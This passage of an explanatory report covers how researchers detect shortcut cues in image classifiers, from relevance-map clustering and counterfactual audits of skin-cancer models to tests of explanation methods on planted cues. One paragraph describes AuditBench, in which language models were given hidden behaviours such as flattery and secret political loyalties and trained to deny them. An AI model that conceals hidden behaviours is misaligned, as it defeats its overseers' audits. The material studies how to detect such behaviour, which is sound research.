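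Kauffmann and colleagues found this kind of similarity in PubMedCLIP, a foundation model adapted to medical images. They built a COVID-19 classifier on it, using X-rays from a large National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection and a smaller one from GitHub. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative X-rays, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH X-ray in the test set correctly, but its false positive rate on the GitHub X-rays was 40%. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented some pairs of COVID-positive X-rays as similar because of their text annotations.

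All 70 positive test films came from GitHub, as did 25 of the 70 negative ones, so the 40% amounts to 10 films. A classifier that called every GitHub film positive and every NIH film negative would have had a balanced accuracy of about 82%. The overall 88.6% is therefore weak evidence that the classifier could recognise the disease. Anyone who knew where each film came from could have found the problem by measuring accuracy separately for each collection. BiLRP could signal a problem without that information. The error rates alone, however, would fit any cue that marks the GitHub films, including their text.

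PubMedCLIP is an adaptation of CLIP, a general model that learns by matching pictures with their captions. CLIP also relied on text. A classifier built on CLIP scored 85.0% at distinguishing eight kinds of truck, but its score fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo from garbage-truck photographs to every image. A network trained with labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%, and the watermark had similarly little effect on Anders and colleagues' network. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not rely on the logo, but they did rely on people in photographs of fish.

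The researchers trace these differences partly to the training methods. Text and faces help a model match a picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins instead learn to match altered crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is a useful landmark for that task. More data would not necessarily remove such a preference. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, describes foundation models as a single point of failure for everything built on them.

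### When better images make a detector worse

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a detector for manufacturing defects in pictures of products such as bottles and pills. It compares each new picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of defect-free products, and flags it if even the closest ones are too different. Most of the relevance fell on the actual defects, but some was spread across the background, and the pixel maps did not show why.

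To find out, the researchers described each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to very fine detail, and used LRP to score each pattern. The relevance in the background came mostly from fine detail, so the detector was partly relying on noise to identify defects. The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths the transitions between pixels. This removed much of the fine detail and lowered the anomaly scores. More defective products then fell below the alarm threshold, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

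The finding also suggested blurring every picture before it reached the detector, which raised the detector's F1 score under the new resizing method from 0.80 to 0.93. (F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct; 1 is perfect.) For CLIP, the researchers switched off the features in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. This raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% without lowering accuracy on the original pictures. Repairing the foundation model this way could help every classifier built on it instead of just one.

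### A cue that is present in every image

SpRAy groups maps by their differences, so a cue that a model uses in the same way on every image may not produce a separate cluster. An average map or a comparison between differently prepared datasets may then be more informative. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used both, along with SpRAy, to study 990 brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from people without it, matched for age and sex.

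Skull-stripping is a common step that uses software to remove everything except the brain from a scan. The researchers trained the same type of network on scans with and without this step. They also made versions of the scans with every point either black or white, which removed the texture of the brain tissue but kept its shape. Average accuracy was 71% on the unstripped scans and 82% on the stripped ones. With the texture removed, networks trained on stripped scans still reached 78% to 82%. The relevance maps for the stripped scans were concentrated at the edge of the brain.

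The networks therefore seem to have relied mostly on the brain's outline and volume, which the researchers call a shortcut created by skull-stripping. But Alzheimer's disease does shrink the brain, so an outline that reflects real shrinkage is a legitimate cue. The cue may not work on other scans if the outline depends on how the software cuts out the brain.

A test on the researchers' own Austrian data supports their concern. The network trained on stripped scans fell to 73%, while the one trained on unstripped scans scored 72%, about the same as before, so skull-stripping gave almost no advantage. Brain volumes also differed systematically between the two datasets in the stripped scans, but not in the unstripped ones. However, the Austrian patients and healthy volunteers came from two separate studies, so other differences between the studies could have affected the results.

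### What it costs and which cues it misses

Lapuschkin and colleagues report that SpRAy takes only seconds to show how a classifier's strategies divide up, but interpreting the clusters takes much longer. Anders and colleagues divided classes into as many as 32 clusters. With 32 clusters per class, the 1,000 ImageNet classes would give 32,000 clusters, and a person spending one minute on each would need more than 500 hours. Ranking the classes shortens the work but risks missing cues in classes with low scores. BiLRP involves even more comparisons, since 100 images make 4,950 pairs.

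The person also needs to know the subject. Anyone can see that a watermark is not part of a horse, but deciding whether relevance at the edge of a brain reflects disease or image processing requires knowing about both.

Rare cues may not form clusters. If each map links to its six nearest neighbours, a cue that appears in only six images cannot form a separate group, because each of those maps must link to at least one map outside the six. Cues that change position between images are also hard to cluster, because SpRAy compares maps position by position. That probably explains why the horse photographs produced two clusters for one source tag. If a chest drain appears in a different place on every X-ray, the maps that highlight it could be scattered across many clusters.

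A diffuse cue can cause the opposite problem because it adds a little relevance almost everywhere, so the maps may differ too little to separate. In the defect detector, the cue became clear only when the researchers switched from pixels to wave patterns. Anders and colleagues found that clustering relevance from a network's hidden layers can help with complex cues. For instance, clustering at an intermediate layer revealed the bare upper bodies in the swimming-trunks class.

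They also tested SpRAy on cues they had planted. They made ten versions of a dataset of handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the examples of a different digit in each, and trained a network on every version. The coloured and uncoloured examples separated clearly for six of the ten digits. Some of the other networks had barely learned the colour, so there was little to find. But the network trained with coloured 8s had a separability score close to zero even though it often mistook other digits in that colour for 8s. A model can therefore depend on a shortcut even when its maps do not form distinct clusters.

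## Testing whether a suspected cue drives the output

A relevance map shows where a model's evidence lies in an image, but not what the evidence is. If the map highlights a mole, the classifier could be using the mole's colour, border or size, or the hair growing across it. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used three popular methods to make maps for a skin-cancer classifier, but learned little except that it might be using the mole itself. Su-In Lee, who co-led the research, explains in the University of Washington Allen School's article *More than skin deep* (2024) that location is not enough because the features that matter on skin overlap and differ in texture and tone.

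A highlighted region is therefore only a hypothesis about the cue, which researchers test by changing the cue and keeping everything else the same.

### Removing or inserting the cue

The easiest test is to remove the cue from images that contain it. If the score falls, as it did when researchers cut the source tag out of a horse photograph, the cue probably contributed to the output. If the score stays the same, the model probably did not need the cue for that image.

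Covering a suspected cue can lower the model's score even if the model doesn't rely on that cue. A grey box or blurred patch may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the score. The box may also hide legitimate evidence, such as the edge of the lung behind a chest drain. Covering a patch of the same size elsewhere is a useful control, because a similar drop there would count against the hypothesis that the cue drives the output.

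An insertion test adds the cue to images where it does not belong. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes an unusually clean example. Researchers compared the outputs of a skin-cancer classifier approved in Europe on images taken before and after they marked the skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink. They found that the classifier relied partly on the ink. Because the ink was real, the images contained no editing artefacts. A digitally pasted cue can have unnatural edges or lighting that the model may react to instead.

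Removing a suspected cue and inserting it can give different results. Suppose a classifier reports melanoma whenever it detects either ink or dark pigment. Erasing the ink beside a dark melanoma doesn't change the output, because the pigment is enough, but adding ink beside a pale mole does. If the classifier instead needs both ink and pigment, erasing the ink changes the output and adding ink beside the pale mole does not. A negative result from one test is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the cue.

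### Training a model on the cue alone

Researchers can also measure how well a cue predicts the label by itself. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, did this with view markers, which state which breast a mammogram shows and from what angle. They removed all the breast tissue from the images and trained a model to predict cancer from the markers. It reached an AUC of 0.691 on US exams and 0.542 on UK exams.

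The US result was possible because cancer was about twice as common in training images without markers (2.6%) as in those with markers (1.2%). In the UK data, the two rates were much closer, at 17.7% and 20.4%.

An AUC well above 0.5 for the cue-only model shows that the data contain a usable shortcut, but not that a model trained on whole images would use it. Tsue and colleagues did not test whether such a model would use the markers, because they removed everything outside the breast before training their other models. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the cue is harmless in that dataset, unless it becomes informative in combination with something else or the cue-only model trained badly.

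They did find that a model trained on breast images used differences between the US and UK data. About 31% of the UK screening exams in the test set showed cancer, compared with 0.9% of the US ones. The model's AUC was 0.838 on US exams and 0.892 on UK exams, but 0.945 on the two sets combined. In the combined set, the model could rank a UK cancer above a healthy US exam just by recognising the country. Its AUC was 0.367 higher on UK cancers and healthy US exams than on US cancers and healthy UK exams, where the country was misleading. Training on equal numbers of cancers from each country, and equal numbers of healthy exams, reduced this gap to 0.092. The combined AUC fell to 0.920, although the AUC for each country rose.

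### Generating counterfactual images

Many cues are too intricate to cut out or paste in. For example, it is hard to remove an irregular pigment pattern from a mole without altering the rest of the mole. A generative model can attempt such edits. Researchers can either specify a change or train the generative model to find changes that alter the classifier's output. The second approach can reveal cues that nobody suspected.

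The generator can also change features that the classifier does not use. DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier trained on images that had no red dots in the corner and a generator trained on images in which every melanoma had one. In an earlier version of their technique, the generator altered the dot as well as the mole, which could have led an investigator to conclude wrongly that the classifier used the dot. That version pushed each generated image to resemble real images with the same classification, including any irrelevant features they shared. When the researchers changed the technique so that generated images only had to resemble real images in general, the generator no longer altered the dot.

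### The dermatology audit

DeGrave and colleagues used the improved technique to audit five classifiers that can separate melanomas from harmless look-alikes, and published the journal version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two were academic models (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), two came from smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), and the fifth was a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition.

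The audit used 20,260 dermoscopic images (taken through a magnifying instrument) from the ISIC dataset and 889 ordinary clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each dataset, ten in all. Each generator had to produce realistic images that received the requested score, and had to roughly recover the original image from an altered one.

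The generator made two versions of each original, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, instead of with the original, guards against treating a change that the generator makes to every image as a cue. The researchers discarded pairs that did not receive the two different classifications or had visible artefacts. They kept 100 originals from ISIC and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

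Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently. They did not know which image the classifier had called malignant, and the researchers shuffled the classifiers and the order of the images. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words, then mostly chose from the resulting list.

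| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Usually more malignant | Established sign |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant | Established sign |
| Blue-white veil over the mole | More malignant, mainly in the competition model | Established sign |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Varied by classifier | Not in diagnostic guidelines |
| More textured nearby skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Doubtful |
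| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | Doubtful |
| Pinker nearby skin | Varied by classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |

Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It had its usual effect except when ModelDerm classified dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never trained on. The classifiers therefore used much of the same evidence as doctors, but also used features that doctors would not.

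The researchers checked one of the doubtful features without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images by a fixed formula and recorded the change in each classifier's output. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is good evidence that colour balance affects the classifiers. The evidence for the other features is weaker, because no comparable formula can add or remove a feature such as a blue-white veil.

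The audit also tested the five classifiers on DDI, a set of 282 clinical images that none of them had trained on, and all five performed unsatisfactorily. The doubtful cues may have contributed to these results, but DDI also includes more varied skin tones and rare conditions, and probably harder cases, since every lesion had needed a biopsy. Using the same evidence as doctors did not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers detected melanoma more accurately.

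In clinical photographs, darker skin around the mole consistently went with malignant classifications. The generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the audit did not establish whether the classifiers respond to skin tone directly. DeGrave adds in the dissertation that the results of further brightness experiments depended on the method. DeGrave also warns that this type of generator may be poor at changing a mole's size, so the audit could have missed that a classifier uses size. The dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of a feature's effect but not on how often it appeared, so the frequencies are only a rough guide to importance.

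### Chest X-rays with requested changes

Newer audits start by making a specific change to the input. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays. Adding one disease also changed the scores that all four existing models tested gave for the other diseases. Adding a lung mass raised even the least affected model's scores for all the diseases.

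The researchers interpret this as shortcut learning, but some of the higher scores may have been correct, because radiologists who checked the generated images often did find an enlarged heart. They found it in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other requested conditions, and in 92% of the images requested to show fluid in the lungs.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues tested a cue whose strength they controlled. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, each on data with a different correlation between the fluid and the direction of the X-ray beam. Sicker patients often have their X-rays taken lying down, which changes the direction. They then generated a copy of each X-ray as if the beam had come from the other side. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no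 correlation to 47% with the strongest, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

The rise above 11% is better evidence of a shortcut than the 47% by itself. Some predictions may have changed because the generator altered the signs of disease. When the researchers checked the generated images with a separate classifier, its output matched the original label for fluid only about 73% of the time after a change of view.

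*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues against using separate generators, because they add ambiguity and are sensitive to training choices. Its method instead takes evidence that the classifier already uses for positive predictions and transfers it into other images.

### Switching off or replacing a component

Researchers can also intervene inside the network to test whether the output depends on a component that responds to the cue. In an ablation, they set the component's activation to zero or to its average over many images. A change in the output suggests that the model uses the component.

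Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another input. For example, researchers run a model on an X-ray with a chest drain and on a copy with the drain erased. They save the component's activation from the second run, then repeat the first run with the saved value in place of the original. Suppose the model's score is 0.9 with the drain and 0.3 without it. If patching lowers the first score to 0.4, it removes five-sixths of the drain's effect:

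(0.9 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 5/6

If the score stays at 0.9, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may carry the same information. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the component can produce the effect by itself.

Setting an activation to zero can create a state that never occurs with real images, as can covering part of an image with a grey box. A patched value comes from a real run, so it is less likely to be extreme, but it can still be inconsistent with the other activations. The result also depends on how the two inputs differ. If erasing the drain also blurred the lung, the patch would include the effect of the blur.

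*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why negative results should be interpreted carefully. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. These features are often easier to interpret than the activations themselves. The study suppressed eight features one at a time, testing each on 50 images, and no prediction changed. Blurring parts of the images had a much larger effect. The study concludes that the classifier's evidence was spread across several features and locations.

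Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used sparse autoencoder features to find suspicious cues. In their set of 1,152 chest X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that was not told which X-rays contained drains, rated the 120 features that best separated the two groups. It gave 38 of them at least 8 out of 10 for being spurious, including features for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

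The researchers then trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on these cues. They grouped patients by whether they had the disease and whether they had a drain. Without the penalty, accuracy in the worst of these four groups was 33.3%. With it, some versions matched or exceeded the 56.0% achieved by a classifier trained on balanced data. Penalising several directions in the activations worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains vary in position or the direction for drains missed other cues. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so each patient accounted for 4 percentage points of a group's accuracy.

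### Who decides that a cue is spurious

A test can establish that a cue affects the output, but people still have to decide whether the model should use it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers make that judgement, starting with 65 papers. Very few used the statistical definition of a spurious correlation as one that is not causal. Instead, researchers objected to cues because they were irrelevant to the task, did not generalise to new data, were not what a human would use, or caused social or ethical harm.

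These grounds can conflict. Brown spots near a mole are not in the guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, so a classifier that uses them differs from a doctor who follows the guidelines. But the spots can be a sign of sun damage, and DeGrave cites a later study that found more sun damage around melanomas than around benign moles. The same study found that sun damage helped people diagnose another skin condition, actinic keratosis. Rejecting the cue because it looked odd would have discarded real information. There is no similar justification for using pink skin caused by a camera's colour balance.

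Annotators cannot list some cues because they cannot see them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which neural networks predicted patients' race from medical images in which experts could see no sign of it.

The wording of the question also affects how many features score highly. When Fel and colleagues asked the language model only about tubes and similar devices, 24 features scored at least 8, compared with 38 when they asked about anything that was not evidence of disease. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, recommend having experts from several disciplines interpret the cues. A dermatologist can judge whether brown spots make medical sense, but someone who knows the cameras is more likely to recognise a colour-balance problem. Someone also has to know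 whether the cue will mean the same thing among the patients the model will serve.

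## What explanations miss and when they raise false alarms

People can only test a cue once they suspect it. If they look through a model's relevance maps and nothing seems wrong, how much should that reassure them? The answer depends on how often the method reveals a shortcut when there is one (its detection rate, d) and how often it appears to reveal one when there is none (its false alarm rate, a). If the probability that the model uses a shortcut was q before the inspection, then after a clean result it is

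q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model relies on a shortcut, and that an explanation method raises a false alarm for 10% of models that don't. If the method detects 80% of shortcuts, finding none lowers the probability to about 9%. If it detects only 30% of them, the probability is still 25%. To estimate the detection and false alarm rates, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know, so they plant the shortcuts themselves.

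### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

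The researchers checked whether each network had learned the cue by computing a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to the cue's class. If 90 out of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when a tag is added, the score is 0.9. They treated a network as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

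They then compared relevance maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. Two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three main comparisons:

- Known cue: the cue-reliant network's maps for images with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
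- Unknown cue: the two networks' maps for images without the cue. A high score means that nothing in the maps would alert a user.
- False alarm: the two networks' maps for images with the cue. A high score means that the normal network also appears to rely on it.

They tested four ways of making maps. One uses plain gradients, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the network. The average scores for bone age were:

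| Method | Known cue, tag | Known cue, blur | Unknown cue, tag | Unknown cue, blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

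All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, so someone who already suspected the tag could use them to confirm it. None marked the blur well. The methods also tended to highlight the tag even when the network didn't use it. The normal network's maps for tagged X-rays scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the ideal map of a network that relied only on the tag.

The researchers conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. For three of the methods, the scores of 0.35 to 0.39 show only weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a user usually has no normal copy of the network to compare with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues could find the source tag without suspecting it because many of the horse photographs contained it.

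Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. In concept testing, the user collects examples of a concept, such as images with tags, and measures how sensitive a class's score is to that concept. Concept testing detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but had limited success with the blur. It produced false alarms less readily than the maps. When the researchers tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they could not use the results to tell cue-reliant networks from normal ones. The other method ranks training images by their influence on one prediction. It could reveal the tag only if the user chose a test image with a tag and noticed that the top-ranked training images had one too.

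### Two hundred people judge the networks

The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. The median answers were:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Cue-reliant network, no warning | Cue-reliant network, warning |
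|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept testing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept testing rejected the cue-reliant network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad maps and concept testing lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject it. Influential training images lowered the normal network's rating just as much, so they did not help people tell the two networks apart.

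### Evidence that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people fail to notice it. The researchers replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 normal ones, all on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which kind had produced each explanation from the remaining 60.

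The classifier's accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the cue, the dataset and the type of explanation. Guessing would give 50%. On one dataset, it scored about 99% or more for all three cues using maps from Integrated Gradients. It did almost as well on pictures that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it, where the maps showed nothing obvious to a person.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores in the earlier study. In a synthetic test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, and perfect maps scored 1.000. Their classifier separated the two much better, with an accuracy of 51% for the noise maps and 82% for the perfect ones. So a high similarity score alone is weak evidence that a map marks the cue.

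Their result does not solve the problem of unknown cues, because the classifier learned from networks that relied on the same cue it was later tested on. Anyone who could assemble those networks would already know the cue. But the result supports having software compare many maps, as SpRAy does, since software may find patterns too faint for a person to see.

But SpRAy's task is harder than the classifier's, because it uses maps from only one network and can miss a shortcut that changes all of them in the same way. A person must also judge whether an unusual cluster is legitimate, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes, and that is difficult if they can't see the pattern.

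### Maps that barely depend on the model

Guided Backpropagation was the best of the four methods at marking the tag, but also the most prone to false alarms. An earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), suggests why. In it, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, making new maps at each stage. They also trained a new network to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its maps with the original network's. A map that explains what the network learned should change in both checks.

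Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using gradients at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A hospital tag has sharp edges, so such a method would probably highlight it whether or not the network used it.

In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original almost immediately. Someone judging by eye could easily miss this change, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are meaningless. A map that passes these checks depends on the network's weights, but it could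 still highlight the wrong things.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features received automated interpretability ratings similar to those for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values, and the interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. A feature that appears to represent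 chest drains therefore still needs an intervention test.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then measured this conflict in several ways, including feature agreement, which is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only those in the same position. If one method's top three features are age, prior offences and sex, in that order, and another's are prior offences, age and sex, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

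For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explanation methods. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. But LIME and KernelSHAP, which both alter whole regions of an image and measure how the output changes, had a correlation of 0.90. Agreement can also be high partly because there are few features to choose from. The researchers compared top-five lists on COMPAS data, which had only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6.

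They also asked people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. It is better to choose a method based on the question being asked, because two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a gradient measures how a small change to the input affects the output, whereas Integrated Gradients takes the difference between the outputs for the input and a baseline and divides it among the input features.

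### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Confusing those two questions can lead to serious mistakes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on baseline inputs, much like conservation in LRP. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

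Consider two models with a single feature:

f(x) = 0.75x² − x

g(x) = −0.25x

Both models output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and −0.25 at x = 1, so by completeness the feature's score is −0.25 in both. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to about −0.19 and g falls to about −0.28. The score correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but a user cannot tell from it whether a small increase in x will raise or lower the output.

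The theorem extends this to any class of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. No test based only on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to predict whether the output will rise or fall nearby, or whether it responds to the feature at all, any better than guessing. A score of zero for a watermark therefore does not prove that the model ignores it. Because the guarantee has to cover every model in the class, a user who knows more about the model may do better. For a linear model, for example, the scores reveal the behaviour.

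In experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, so they are weak evidence about larger cues such as tags.

Correlated features also limit explanations, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows with a computer-checked proof. If two features carry nearly the same information, their order of importance may differ between equally accurate models. A ranking faithful to each model will then change when developers retrain, and one that stays the same will be wrong for some models. Leaving the two features tied avoids both problems but makes the ranking incomplete.

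Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. They calculate that, if the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of cases where the model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms. The user still has to know which pixels to change. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that experts should verify a model's predictions instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. A team can decide whether explanations are still worth using by measuring how often they reveal a real shortcut.

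### Testing the method on a planted cue

A team can estimate the detection and false alarm rates for its own model and data as follows:

1. Choose a cue that resembles the suspected kind of shortcut in size, visibility and frequency, and add it to one class in a copy of the training data.
2. Train several copies of the model on the altered data and several on the original data, each from different random starting weights.
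3. Use the spurious score to check which copies rely on the cue.
4. Show the explanations to people who know neither the cue nor which copies rely on it, and ask them to report anything suspicious.
5. Record how often they find the cue in the copies that rely on it and how often they report a cue that a copy does not use.

Testing a handful of copies gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If people find the cue in all ten cue-reliant copies, the true rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). A report that a normal copy relies on a shortcut also needs checking before it counts as a false alarm, because the original data may contain a real shortcut.

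In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) show why the third step matters. They trained five sound classifiers on clips in which one class always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the classifiers did significantly worse without the extra sound. The fifth was trained on clips of dogs with clocks but did not rely on the clocks, so an explanation that left them out was correct.

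One method for explaining audio classifiers finds the moments that matter most to the classifier, has six audio-language models describe them and keeps the descriptions that at least three models agree on. It clearly identified three of the four planted shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". None of the planted cues appeared in the results for the five classifiers without shortcuts. But the results for applause included "beep" and "explosion", which could have worried someone who didn't know what had been planted. The beep probably came from music that the method had cut off abruptly, and the explosion was a misdescription of the applause.

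False alarm rates can also depend on whether one counts whole datasets or individual classes. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports detecting 79% of planted shortcuts without flagging any clean dataset. In datasets with one shortcut class, however, the method correctly cleared only 83% of the other classes. Running many tests also increases the number of false alarms. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns against testing 512 features without a statistical correction. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would appear to matter by chance even if none did.

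To build the *AuditBench* benchmark, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 language models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so a test of explanations should include whoever will interpret them. The benchmark does not measure false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised.

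An easier check, which needs no planted cue, is to remove the regions a map highlights and measure how much the output changes. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, cautions that the result depends on choices such as the size of the removed patches and what replaces them.

The choice of planted cue matters just as much. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution methods tend to highlight whatever stands out visually, so a conspicuous cue can make a method look better than it is. A team worried about a subtle effect of image processing, like that of skull-stripping, would learn little from testing its method on a bright hospital tag.

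## Explanations shaped to make a model look sound

The explanations in the previous section misled people by accident, but people can also design explanations to mislead. The company that supplies a model often supplies the explanation too, and it has a reason to prefer one that makes the model look sound.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish adversarial settings from cooperative ones such as debugging, where everyone wants to find the faults. Their main adversarial example is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so the bank benefits from giving one that nobody can contest. The purchase of a medical model by a hospital falls between the two. The hospital and the supplier both want the model to work, but the supplier may gain from hiding a weakness.

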